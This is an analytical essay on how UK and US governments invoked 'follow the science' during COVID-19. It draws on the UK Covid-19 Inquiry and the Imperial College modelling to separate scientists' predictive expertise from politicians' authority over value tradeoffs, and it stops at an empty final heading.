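# "Follow the science" in COVID-19 policy: expert authority over tradeoffs between health, liberty, education and the economy

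## What had to be decided in the pandemic, and who was meant to decide?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments claimed, in various wordings, to "follow the science", meaning that scientific advice dictated or justified what they did. The disease spread around the world in early 2020, but mass vaccination began only at the end of that year, so governments fought the virus with non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs or vaccines), such as stay-at-home orders and school closures. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through populations, could estimate how many infections and deaths a measure would prevent, but they had no special expertise in how much schooling, freedom or income people should give up to save a life. The same problem arises when people ask any adviser who predicts well, whether a scientist or an AI system, what they should want.

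### From first spread to the end of restrictions

The virus came from China, and Italy was the first European country to have a large outbreak. Most of the UK dates below come from the *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry into how the UK's four governments made their decisions. The date when the last restrictions ended comes from a statement on the *Module 2 Report* by Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry.

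| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The virus spreads beyond China; the UK's scientific advisers hold their first meeting about it on 22 January |
| 16 March 2020 | The UK government advises people to isolate when ill and to keep their distance from others |
| 20 March 2020 | Schools in England close to most pupils |
| 23 March 2020 | Prime Minister Boris Johnson announces the first lockdown |
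| Late March 2020 | Most US governors have closed businesses and restricted movement |
| 4 July 2020 | England lifts most of its restrictions |
| September 2020 | Pupils of all ages return to school in England |
| October–November 2020 | In a second wave, Northern Ireland (16 October), Wales (23 October) and England (5 November) bring back tight restrictions |
| December 2020 | The UK approves a vaccine and starts vaccinating; the more transmissible Alpha variant spreads |
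| January–March 2021 | England locks down again, and its schools close to most pupils until 8 March |
| From March 2021 | The Delta variant emerges; the four governments delay planned relaxations while vaccination continues |
| Winter 2021–22 | The Omicron variant, less severe but much more transmissible, causes another wave |
| May 2022 | The last UK restrictions end |

Ball (2021) writes in *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* that the UK first planned to let the virus spread slowly enough for hospitals to cope. Modelling studies published on 16 March 2020 forecast a very high death toll and an overloaded health service under that plan, and a week later the government ordered people to stay at home.

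The US never had a single national lockdown. Most governors had acted by 30 March, according to *Scope of Federal Authority to Alter State Responses to COVID-19* (2020), a National Governors Association memorandum for governors' offices. They lifted their orders at different times. On 15 May, roughly 20 states and the District of Columbia still had stay-at-home orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Authority to Lift or Modify State and Local COVID-19 'Stay-at-Home' Orders* (2020).

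### What the rules stopped people from doing

A lockdown is a general legal order to stay at home except for listed purposes. England's took effect at 1 p.m. on 26 March 2020, three days after Johnson announced it. Regulation 6 of the *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* barred people from leaving home "without reasonable excuse". Its non-exhaustive list of excuses included buying food or medicine, exercising, getting medical help, giving blood, caring for someone vulnerable, attending court, escaping a risk of harm, and doing work that was not reasonably possible at home. The list did not include visiting a friend for company.

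Non-essential shops, museums, entertainment businesses and places of worship closed at the same time, according to *Restrictions on Movement due to the Coronavirus Pandemic across England*, a guide for the Law Library of Congress (Feikert-Ahalt, 2020). Places of worship could still hold funerals and broadcast services, but weddings and baptisms stopped. The police could fine people, break up gatherings, use reasonable force to take a person home and, in some circumstances, make arrests.

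During school closures in England, schools still admitted vulnerable children and the children of essential workers. Other pupils had to learn at home as best their schools and families could manage.

The Health Secretary had to review the English restrictions at least every 21 days and to end any that he no longer thought necessary against the spread of infection. At the first review, on 16 April, he kept them all. The government then set five conditions for easing them, which Feikert-Ahalt lists:

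- the National Health Service could cope;
- daily deaths were falling steadily;
- data from the government's scientific advisers showed infections falling to a manageable level;
- supplies of tests and protective equipment could meet demand;
- easing would not bring a second peak that overwhelmed the health service.

All five concern infection or medical care. None covers schooling, income or liberty, though the advice behind the April decision included a warning that relaxing early would do the economy more damage over a longer period.

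### Four goods in play

Health, liberty, education and the economy were all at stake, and people lost some of each. A year after the first lockdown, about 186 people in every 100,000 in the UK had died of COVID-19, by Ball's figure. Among the limits on liberty, regulation 6 allowed a person to go to a friend's funeral only if none of the friend's household or close family was attending. Pupils in most year groups in England spent the whole summer term of 2020 out of the classroom. Small shops and restaurants that depended on passing trade lost much of their income.

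A value tradeoff is a choice in which more of one good thing, such as lives saved, means less of another, such as schooling. *The Post-Normal Challenges of COVID-19* (Rainey, Mormina and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from the pandemic: when children should go back to school, who should get the vaccine first, and how to balance saving lives against protecting livelihoods. The losses also fell on different people. Rainey and colleagues point out that older people faced most of the medical risk, while younger people were more likely to suffer economically. A complete shutdown could hit poor households harder than others, but so could light rules, because people who work in crowded places would be exposed to the virus more often.

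Ball denies that governments had to choose between saving lives and saving the economy, because the countries with the fewest deaths also tended to suffer the least economic damage. He grants that lockdowns had severe economic costs, but argues that the UK was bound to need one and that imposing it early was the cheapest option. Whether health and the economy conflict is a question about consequences, and the answer depends partly on how far ahead one looks. A café owner with three weeks' savings and a finance minister planning for three years could accept the same forecast and still face different choices.

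### Means and ends

Suppose a singer has cancer of the voice box and can choose between two treatments. Surgery gives her the better chance of surviving five years but takes away her natural voice. Radiotherapy will probably preserve her voice, but her odds of survival are somewhat worse. Her surgeon knows those odds far better than she does. He has instrumental competence, the skill of predicting which means will achieve a given end.

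It is up to her to decide how much her voice is worth against the extra chance of survival. She has authority over ends, meaning the right to decide which ends to pursue and how much each counts. Better statistics would help the surgeon predict what each treatment will do, but the choice would still be hers. He may well recommend a treatment, but a good recommendation has to start from what she has told him she cares about.

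In the pandemic, epidemiologists had roughly the surgeon's role, but nobody had quite the singer's, because she decides about her own body, whereas a lockdown binds millions of people who want different things. In a democracy, elected politicians have the authority to decide which goals to pursue for them, and they answer to voters for how they use it. Both the UK and the US organized their pandemic advice around some version of this division, with experts advising and elected politicians deciding.

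### The United Kingdom: SAGE, two chief advisers and ministers

Two officials delivered most of the scientific advice to the UK government. Patrick Vallance, a clinical academic, was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science. Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist and specialist in infectious diseases, was the Chief Medical Officer for England, the government's principal medical adviser. They co-chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, which gave ministers a single agreed statement of the science.

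SAGE has no standing members. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's full report on decision-making, Hallett (2025) describes it as a body that brings together experts for a particular emergency and does not make policy. Before 2020 governments had used it for short crises, but for COVID-19 it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

SAGE's work usually began with questions from officials at the centre of government. Specialist sub-groups on subjects such as modelling and human behaviour prepared papers, which the scientists then discussed. A secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement, and the two chairs, Vallance and Whitty, signed them off and sent them round government. They also briefed the Prime Minister in person. Civil servants from the Treasury and Johnson's office could watch the meetings, but could speak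 only to ask questions or clear up a point. SAGE received little feedback. The chairs did not report ministers' private discussions to it, and some of its scientists told the inquiry that they could only guess what effect their advice had had.

SAGE's remit did not cover the economic consequences of a measure. Ministers relied mainly on the Treasury for those, and Hallett found that the government set up no economic counterpart to SAGE. Ministers were responsible for weighing the medical, economic, social and practical considerations together and deciding. Vallance told the inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". Johnson said that after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February 2020 he could see that many of the coming decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve, but his ministers went on telling the public that they were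 following the science.

Legally, the decision also belonged to ministers. The Health Secretary made the lockdown regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and a committee of the UK Parliament complained that such laws often took effect without Parliament's prior approval. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counts 582 pieces of secondary legislation on coronavirus by 3 March 2022. Of these, 417 became law when a minister signed them and remained law unless the Commons or the Lords voted within 40 days to annul them. Another 118 also took effect on signature but lapsed unless Parliament approved them within a set time.

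Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, so each had its own medical and scientific advisers and set its own restrictions. In Northern Ireland, even the formal roles did not clearly separate advising from deciding. Michael McBride, the Chief Medical Officer there, had policy responsibilities in the health department and also advised ministers. He told the inquiry that it could seem as if he was trying "to wear two hats". Hallett recommended making the post purely advisory.

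### The United States: federal advisers, governors and school boards

In the US, state and local governments held most of the power to order closures. Stay-at-home orders fall under their police power, the general authority to protect health and safety, as the Congressional Research Service explained in a May 2020 note. Governors issued most of the orders, and some counties and cities issued their own. President Donald Trump claimed on 13 April 2020 that his authority to lift such orders "is total", but Law360 doubted this in *Trump Likely Doesn't Have Power To Reopen Businesses*.

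Decisions about schools were even more local. Governors closed schools across most of the country in the spring of 2020, but elected school boards run most American school districts, and in many states these boards decided whether classrooms would reopen that autumn.

The best-known experts worked for the federal government, which could give advice but had little power to order closures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance for states, schools and businesses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded and carried out medical research. Anthony Fauci, who became the public face of the scientific advice, directed its institute for infectious diseases. He and the CDC's director sat on the White House Coronavirus Task Force, which coordinated the federal response and briefed the president and the press.

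The CDC also made rules that people had to obey, in addition to giving advice. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act allows federal health officials to make regulations necessary to stop disease from crossing state lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361*. The CDC used that power to order landlords across the country to halt evictions, reasoning that people who lost their homes might move into crowded housing and spread the virus. The Congressional Research Service observed that the order could be classed as economic regulation as much as public health.

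On 12 May 2020 Fauci and three other federal health officials testified at a U.S. Senate hearing on reopening the country. The committee's chairman said that in about three months 100,000 public schools would be trying to welcome 50 million students, and asked what Fauci would tell a university chancellor or school principal who had to persuade families to come back. Fauci said that neither a treatment nor a vaccine would be ready in time for the autumn term, and that students would want to know whether they were safe, which was a matter of testing. The Hill's *Fauci to Paul* (2020) reports that Senator Rand Paul later told Fauci he was not "the one person that gets to make a decision". Fauci did not claim to be, and answered, "I don't give advice about anything other than public health." Asked about his dealings with the president, he said that he gave Trump advice based on scientific evidence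 and that Trump also heard other people's opinions, according to Good Morning America's *Coronavirus government response live updates*.

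## Who said they were following the science, and what did they mean?

UK ministers began saying they would "follow the science" in late February 2020. Ball describes them repeating it to the press like a mantra, apparently because they thought it would reassure people. By Hallett's count, some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the 30 press conferences the government held between 17 March and 17 April, the month in which schools closed and the first lockdown began.

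The televised briefings gave the same impression. A senior minister, often Johnson, stood between the chief scientific advisers and announced the policy, and the advisers presented the data meant to explain and justify it. Around late summer ministers began to speak of "listening to" the science instead of "following" it, and by the end of the year they had dropped the old wording. Ball says they dropped it because it was no longer credible, since everyone could see that the government sometimes departed from its advisers' recommendations.

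### Belief, guidance and deference

To "follow the science" could mean at least three things, as the singer with cancer illustrates. She might simply believe her surgeon's figures on survival and voice loss. She might also let the figures guide her, so that a large enough gap in survival would change her mind about keeping her voice. Or she might defer to him and have whichever treatment he recommends.

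A government believes its scientists when it accepts what they report about the virus and the effects of measures against it. It is guided by them when it weighs that evidence alongside other things, such as jobs and schooling. It defers to them when it adopts their recommendation as policy. A government could believe its scientists and be guided by them but still keep schools open, even if they recommended closing them.

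Two Northern Irish ministers described something like guidance in their evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Peter Weir, Northern Ireland's education minister in 2020, said that official scientific advice was "often the central plank" of the government's decisions there but did not dictate them. Robin Swann, the health minister, denied that the phrase put too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians had made the decisions after hearing their advice. Jason Leitch, Scotland's National Clinical Director, defended the phrase more bluntly, saying "It was true to say that we were following the science." It may well have been true of belief and guidance, but to show that it was true of deference, he would have to compare each decision with the advisers' recommendations.

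Some politicians made the distinction in public at the time. On 23 April 2020 Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, said she wanted to start "a grown up conversation" with the public. She said the best scientific advice possible would inform her government's decisions, but the science would "never be exact", so the government would also have to make "very careful judgments". She told the Inquiry that she had sometimes used the slogan and had grown uncomfortable with it. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, also used it occasionally, though he said he had tried to avoid it because science "informed" Welsh decisions. Ann John, a professor of public health at Swansea University, thought Wales had distinguished advice from policy more clearly than the slogan did.

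Many people, however, wanted deference to scientists and were likely to hear "follow the science" as a call for it. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (O'Connor, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) analysed 952 newspaper articles and 603 tweets from the island of Ireland from the first five months of 2020, and found widespread approval of the idea that scientific evidence should determine policy. On 26 March the Irish Times praised a state in which scientific experts had taken the lead and the government played "a support role". In April a Sunday Independent article told readers to "defer to the experts". The paper also cites a US survey from February 2020 in which 69% of respondents wanted scientists to lead the response to the coming pandemic and 14% wanted politicians to.

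The ambiguity was awkward on the island of Ireland, where the governments in Belfast and Dublin both claimed to base their policies on scientific advice yet adopted different measures. Some commentators suspected that they were choosing their evidence to suit themselves. That suspicion is strongest if science dictates policy. If science only guides policy, two governments could accept the same evidence and honestly disagree about what to do, because they had different priorities or different hospitals to protect. But when Swann came under pressure to adopt an all-Ireland approach, he reportedly answered, "We're following the science as it applies to Northern Ireland." An Irish News columnist asked whether chemistry was different in Monaghan and Cavan, two counties just over the border. Swann could have had a point, since an epidemic may be at different stages in two places, but his answer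 didn't allow for the possibility that the two governments had made different judgements.

### American versions

American governors, especially Andrew Cuomo of New York, often invoked science when explaining how they would decide when to reopen. New York State's *A Guide to Reopening New York & Building Back Better* (2020) includes a statement Cuomo made on 2 April, and Rev (2020), a transcription company, published his remarks from a briefing on 18 April. News Sniffer, a website that tracks changes to news articles, preserves a tweet by Phil Murphy, the governor of New Jersey. The other statements in the table come second-hand from the Washington Examiner's *Recalling the twisted tyranny of ‘follow the science’*, an opinion column that attacks the slogan, so its examples were presumably chosen to support that attack.

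| Speaker and date | Words | Reading they need |
|---|---|---|
| Cuomo, 2 April 2020 | Reopening decisions need "no politics", "just the facts and the data and the science" | Deference, since ruling out politics leaves only the experts to decide |
| Cuomo, 18 April 2020 | "Here are the facts, you decide" | Belief |
| Cuomo, April 2020 | "Let the professionals tell us when it's safe to reopen" | Deference |
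| Murphy, April 2020 | "The science says people have to stay away from each other" | Deference |
| Murphy, late April 2020 | The road back will be "driven by data, science and common sense" | Guidance |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California, undated | "SCIENCE — not politics — must be California's guide" | Deference, despite the word "guide" |
| Joe Biden, undated | "Tell the truth, follow the science" | Belief, and guidance towards an agreed goal |

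Cuomo moved between meanings of "follow the science" within a month. On 18 April he separated the facts from his own view of what people should do about them. On 12 May, in another briefing transcribed by Rev (2020), he told New Yorkers to "follow the data, follow the science" and to resist "emotion and politics", and said that this had been the message from day one. His line about professionals hands them value judgments as well as factual questions. Epidemiologists could estimate how many more people would catch the virus if shops reopened, but their expertise could not determine how many extra infections still counted as safe.

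Murphy made his remark about staying apart in an interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, who had asked how he could defend the arrest of 15 Jewish people for worshipping in a synagogue. Murphy said that the question was above his pay grade and that he had not been thinking of the Bill of Rights. His answer to this question about liberty relied on epidemiology, which could show that people who keep apart infect each other less. But his "have to" also assumed that preventing those infections mattered more than worshipping together. One answer in a hostile television interview is weak evidence of how a governor made his decisions, and his tweet, which appealed to common sense, is much milder.

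Biden prefaced his slogan by saying that everyone knew what they needed to do "to beat this virus". Once people agree on that goal, scientists can help them choose how to reach it, but the harder disagreement was over how much else to give up for it.

Legislators made the plainest case for deferring to experts in 2023, after House Republicans introduced a bill to end the ban on unvaccinated foreign travellers. According to the Washington Examiner column, the Democratic leadership opposed the bill, arguing in a memorandum that public health experts should make that decision. Congress had the power to make the decision itself.

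Fauci, the best-known expert, said that the decisions were not his. He had told the Senate that he advised only on public health, and he later challenged his critics to show him a school that he had shut down. He said he had made a public health recommendation that echoed the CDC's, and "people made a decision based on that". The Washington Examiner columnist suspects Fauci was being disingenuous, because he knew how much weight his words carried, but concedes that he was right about who decided. A parent who asked why a school was shut could therefore hear from the governor that the science required it and from Fauci that he had only given advice.

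### What the Inquiry objected to

Witnesses made two main criticisms of the slogan at the UK Inquiry, and Hallett accepted that both had merit. One was that it hid the other considerations behind ministers' decisions. Whitty called it "a misunderstanding, and potentially a misleading one", because economic, social, diplomatic and operational considerations had also, rightly, informed those decisions. Vallance thought ministers had probably wanted to show that they were listening to the evidence, but said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry in its closing submission that balancing competing considerations was the job of elected politicians and that the mantra was "unhelpful" insofar as it obscured this.

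The way the government presented its advice made the problem worse. Angela McLean, who succeeded Vallance in 2023, pointed out that scientists stood beside ministers at the press conferences while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. From 29 May 2020 the government published SAGE's minutes, but it did not publish the economic advice it received, which drew on patchy analysis. Hallett found that economic considerations nevertheless strongly influenced the easing of England's restrictions that summer. A member of the public who read everything available could reasonably have concluded that ministers consulted only scientists.

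Hallett's main concern was accountability. If voters think scientists dictated a lockdown, they cannot properly judge the ministers who chose it. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on political decision-making, called the phrase "very damaging" for this reason. Hallett agreed that it had obscured ministers' responsibility and thought it might also have contributed to the abuse scientists received.

The other criticism was that "the science" suggested a single settled view. SAGE gave ministers a consensus, but its members often started from different opinions, and the consensus changed as evidence came in. Evans (2021), in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, quotes a 17 February 2020 paper from SAGE's modelling group. Some members thought it a realistic possibility that the virus would start spreading steadily in the UK in the coming weeks. Others thought this more likely and suspected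 it might already be happening. A minister could not follow both opinions, and a public expecting one fixed answer was bound to be confused when policy changed.

The Government Office for Science defended SAGE's use of consensus, saying that a consensus statement sums up current knowledge, explains how certain that knowledge is and why, and does not require anyone to suppress dissent. This is a better defence of SAGE than of the slogan, because the slogan left out the explanation of uncertainty that a good consensus statement contains.

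People outside government could also do little to check the claim. During the month that Hallett examined, the government released two batches of SAGE papers, on 20 and 30 March, but no minutes. It did not name SAGE's participants until 4 May. Vallance said that in earlier crises the minutes had been withheld until the crisis was over, and agreed that this time the government should have published them from the start.

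The main argument for the phrase is that it comforted people. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's First Minister, described following the science as "something of a comfort blanket for society in general", a way of making sure that the government acted rationally on the best available evidence. This argument deserves some weight, because people were frightened in March 2020 and had good reason to want to know that a government asking them to give up a great deal was listening to experts. Ball notes that in the US, Trump and his administration often ignored or disparaged leading scientists. But Foster was giving her impression of the phrase's effect, and ministers could have offered much the same comfort by saying, as Sturgeon did, that they were taking the best advice and would then have to use their judgement.

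### Did politicians use scientists as a shield?

Thomas went further and suggested that decision-makers had used the mantra as a "shield" to hide their own part in unpalatable decisions. The Irish Times had warned on 18 April 2020 that world leaders were using "the science" as a "rhetorical shield against impertinent questions". Vallance, who had observed ministers closely, told the Inquiry that people had developed "a bit of dependency" on science and had at times wanted to "slightly hide behind this".

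The record from before the first lockdown partly supports them. Evans compared the minutes of SAGE's 18 meetings up to 23 March with the government's press conferences over the same period. On 27 February SAGE considered whether to begin with strict measures and lift them gradually, or to begin with a few and add more. It recorded this in the minutes as "a political decision". But when Johnson launched an action plan on 3 March that took the second approach, he presented it as "based on the advice of our world leading scientific experts".

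But he did have scientific support. By 10 March SAGE's own papers advised against starting with the most stringent measures, because lifting them could bring a large second wave. Evans argues that the UK's failure was mainly political, because the minutes made plain to ministers how uncertain the evidence was. He also criticizes both ministers and SAGE for demanding more certainty than anyone could get in time. On his account, ministers relied on the science too much in one respect, because they waited for it to determine when they should act.

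In *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues (2022) compared Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK, using government and scientific documents and media reports. They found that politicians in all four countries relied heavily on scientific advice to justify the first severe restrictions, and that the gap between advice and policy later widened. This is close to what we would expect if politicians used science only as a shield, citing it for unpopular measures but not when the news was good.

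In the Netherlands, Prime Minister Mark Rutte said on 16 March 2020 that "the answer to all questions starts with the knowledge and experience of experts". His government later gave more weight to people's freedom and to business, while its medical advisers remained cautious. Italian ministers cited their scientific committee when they announced harsh measures in the first two waves, but by the third they emphasised economic and social issues more. German experts lent their authority to the first restrictions and then began to disagree, for example over whether to close schools, which left politicians freer to choose. In the UK, SAGE advised a two-week "circuit-breaker" lockdown on 21 September 2020. The government rejected the advice, and England did not lock down again until November.

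Hodges and colleagues argue that politicians need scientific advice to legitimize bad news, such as a national lockdown. But when politicians can bring good news by lifting restrictions, they argue, they tend to be less cautious than their advisers, because they have much to gain from being seen to lead people out of them.

The same pattern could have come about without anyone hiding behind the science. In March 2020 governments knew very little about the virus and had to act fast, so it made sense to rely on the people who knew most. Over the following months, the economic and social harm grew and the public tired of the rules. A government that had sincerely treated science as guidance from the beginning would also have drifted away from its medical advisers as other considerations became more pressing. Hodges and colleagues interpreted documents and did not set out to test causes, so their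 study cannot distinguish this explanation from the shield. It is still strong evidence against deference as a description of what governments did, because British ministers would have locked down in September if they had been deferring to SAGE.

I find the case about effects stronger than the case about motives.

The slogan obscured ministers' responsibility whether or not they wanted it to. The evidence that they did want this is mostly inference by observers such as Vallance and Thomas. The slogan was also unreliable protection against blame. As Hodges and colleagues point out, authoritative advice is hard for a politician to disregard later, and a politician who has claimed to follow it has to explain every departure.

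Politics also influenced the advice more than the slogan implied. The main Dutch advisory group consisted of about forty medical specialists, and its chairman made them present a single view. Early in the pandemic its members would have preferred tougher restrictions, but they took into account that the public might not support them. Ministers also pressed the chairman over measures such as reopening primary schools. In Italy, government-appointed experts rarely contradicted the government in public. A minister who followed such advice was partly following the scientists' judgement about what voters would accept.

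## What could epidemiological advice predict, and what did it leave out?

Much of the science that British ministers said they were following came from epidemic models, which calculate how a virus will spread through a population. A model can estimate deaths and demand for hospital beds under a given set of measures. The simplest kind takes half a page of arithmetic and gives a result close to the best-known British figure of March 2020.

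### From one infection to half a million deaths

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and everyone behaves as usual. If R0 is 2.4, one case leads to 2.4 others, those lead to about 5.8, and the tenth round contains more than 6,000. At six and a half days a round, reaching the tenth round takes about nine weeks.

Growth slows as people recover and become immune, because an infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the virus. Once 58% of the population is immune, each case infects on average only one more (2.4 × 0.42 is about 1), and new infections start to fall. But many people are still infectious at that point and go on to infect others, so the share of people infected rises well past 58% before the epidemic ends.

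To find where it stops, suppose that people mix at random, and call the share of the population eventually infected z. Every infected person makes 2.4 contacts close enough to infect someone. Spread over the whole population, that comes to 2.4 × z such contacts per person, and the chance of having none of them is e^(−2.4z), where e is about 2.718. The people who have none are the ones who escape infection, and their share is 1 − z. So:

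1 − z = e^(−2.4z)

The only nonzero solution is about 0.88, meaning that 88% of people catch the virus. In a population of 66 million, roughly Britain's, that is 58 million people. If the virus kills 0.9% of them (the infection fatality rate), about 520,000 die.

Epidemiologists could estimate hospital demand from the number of infections by simple multiplication. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital, and that 30% of those would need critical care, for ten days each. For 58 million infections, that makes about 2.6 million admissions and 7.7 million days in critical care. Britain could expand to roughly 5,000 critical care beds, which would take more than four years to provide that many days.

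How much a measure can reduce transmission depends on where people get infected. In the Imperial model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. If everyone cut their contacts elsewhere by three quarters for the whole epidemic and changed nothing else, the reproduction number would fall by a quarter, to 1.8. The same equation then gives 73% infected and about 435,000 deaths, only a sixth fewer than without the cut. To make the epidemic shrink from the start, people would have to reduce transmission by nearly 60%.

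### What Imperial College calculated

Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9 on 16 March 2020. They adapted a simulation they had built years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza. Its simulated people lived in households of realistic size and age, went to schools and workplaces at realistic distances, and infected each other there.

With no measures and no change in behaviour, Ferguson and colleagues expected 81% of people to catch the virus and 510,000 to die in Great Britain, with 2.2 million deaths in the US. Their 81% is lower than the 88% above mainly because people don't mix at random. Someone who infects their whole family, for example, has nobody left to infect at home. The two death tolls are closer than the difference in infections would suggest, since a 0.9% fatality rate applied to 81% of 66 million people gives only about 480,000 deaths. The Imperial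 team gave each age group its own fatality rate, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over eighty, so their total depended on who caught the virus as well as on how many did.

They then compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets it run until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1 and keeps it there until a vaccine arrives, which they thought might take 18 months or more. The figures below are for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. The ranges for suppression depend on how severe the epidemic must become before the government imposes distancing.

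| Measures | Deaths | Peak need for critical care beds | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | About 180,000, over 30 times capacity | – |
| Best mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s keep apart | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | 3 months, 4 for over-70s |
| Suppression with schools open: isolation, quarantine, everyone keeps apart | 85,000–98,000 over two years | 9,700–11,000, about twice capacity | Distancing 68–87% of the time |
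| Suppression with schools and most universities closed as well | 8,700–39,000 over two years | 1,200–4,900, within capacity | Distancing 71–78% of the time |

Ferguson and colleagues had revised their critical care estimates only a few days earlier, after seeing what was happening in Italy and in British hospitals. Earlier plans had assumed half as much demand. The team also warned that suppression might fail in the long run, because no government had kept up such disruptive measures for so long.

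### Forecasts and scenarios

The Imperial team's figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario, an estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions, and not a forecast of what would probably happen. Its central assumption was that people would not change their behaviour, which the team called unlikely even without government orders. The UK's lower death toll therefore doesn't refute the figure, and subtracting the actual toll from 510,000 doesn't show how many lives lockdown saved.

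After the UK locked down, Ferguson forecast between 7,000 and 20,000 deaths, according to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths*. By June 2020 the toll stood at 41,128. His forecast was much too low, though critics often accuse him of exaggerating. He told a committee of MPs that far more people had already caught the virus in March than anyone realised, and that he had made "the rather optimistic assumption that somehow the elderly would be shielded".

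Hallett found that ministers never properly grasped the difference between scenarios and predictions. In the autumn of 2020 modellers drafted several "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each describing the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. The government used them in public to help justify England's second lockdown. When events turned out less badly, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions. Whitty told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions", and Ferguson said that critics had cast modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

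A worst case can be a good reason to act even if it is unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But a minister who argues this way should tell the public how likely the worst case is. A scenario without any countermeasures also can't show that a lockdown is better than a lighter restriction. To show that, the government would have needed a second scenario that included the lighter restriction.

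In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". This was a serious handicap, because a leader who waits until hospitals look full will act too late. Hospital admissions reflect infections from two or three weeks earlier, and infections that double every five days grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

### Values that were already in the numbers

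Ferguson and colleagues stated that they did not consider "the ethical or economic implications of either strategy", beyond noting that the decision would not be easy. They expected suppression to cause enormous social and economic harm, but did not estimate how much. They still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", evidently meaning that hospitals could cope under it. Most people would agree that a government must not let intensive care collapse, but that is a judgement about what is tolerable, and it could not have come from a simulation. Someone could instead have treated overloaded hospitals as one very large harm to weigh against others.

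Ferguson wrote in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that scientists have "no more democratic right to determine policy than any other citizen" and should not campaign for particular policies. One sentence in a technical report would have given any minister who read it a recommendation along with the estimates, though that is hardly a campaign.

Report 9 gives its results as deaths and critical care beds, and it counts a death at 25 the same as a death at 85. It treats schools mainly as places where people infect each other. Assuming that children pass on the virus as readily as adults, it estimates that adding school and university closures to the other suppression measures would prevent roughly 60,000 to 75,000 deaths over two years. The only drawback of closure that the team singled out was that hospital staff might have to stay at home with their children. Epidemiologists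 had no way to model what pupils would lose and could not fairly be expected to. Still, a reader comparing the last two rows of the table would see tens of thousands of deaths prevented and no estimate of the harm to pupils.

The time horizon could change which policy looked best. The team first simulated suppression over five months, and the strictest package did best. But they also found that the better a temporary suppression worked, the larger the later epidemic would be without a vaccine, because fewer people would have become immune. A strict lockdown was therefore partly a bet that a vaccine would arrive, as it did. A twenty-year horizon would also have included the later earnings of children who had missed school, which no epidemic model contained.

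The team also chose "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)" assumptions about how well each measure would work. This is sensible if trusting a weak measure would be a worse mistake than imposing an unnecessary one. (Philosophers discuss such choices under the name of inductive risk.)

Modellers also had to decide which policies to model. They guessed at what politicians would accept, and politicians then chose from the policies they had modelled. John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, who sat on SAGE's modelling group, told the Inquiry that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail. He said it spent less time on them in early March than it should have because "it was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable." Even Report 9 did not model a full lockdown that also kept people from going to work. Hallett attributed this caution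 to the government, which had not told its advisers what it was trying to achieve or what it would refuse to do.

### One statement from many opinions

SAGE combined its members' views into a single consensus statement because Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the British response to swine flu had recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

Such a statement was meant to explain how certain it was, but SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who belonged to the modelling group, told the Inquiry that SAGE put "too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views". He thought that a single view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular course. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought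 the advice was less robust because teams from two London institutions, Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, dominated the modelling group.

Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer for England, defended seeking consensus. He argued that if the two chief advisers gave the Prime Minister a range of opinions, he would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's view instead of one that many scientists had tested. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching consensus took at most two extra days, so delay was not a strong objection.

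Hallett sided mostly with Van-Tam. She found that the method had worked on balance, but recommended that the minutes give levels of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and offer ministers a range of options. These changes would answer much of Woolhouse's criticism. Van-Tam's argument is strongest on questions of fact, such as how fast the virus is spreading, where a non-scientist has no good way to choose between experts. It is weaker when members disagree about which measures deserve consideration, because ministers can judge that for themselves if they know the alternatives.

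Whitty pointed out that ministers had other ways to learn about disagreements. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the Prime Minister in person, and officials could watch SAGE debate. But a minister who had only the minutes could easily have thought that everyone agreed.

### The missing economic estimate

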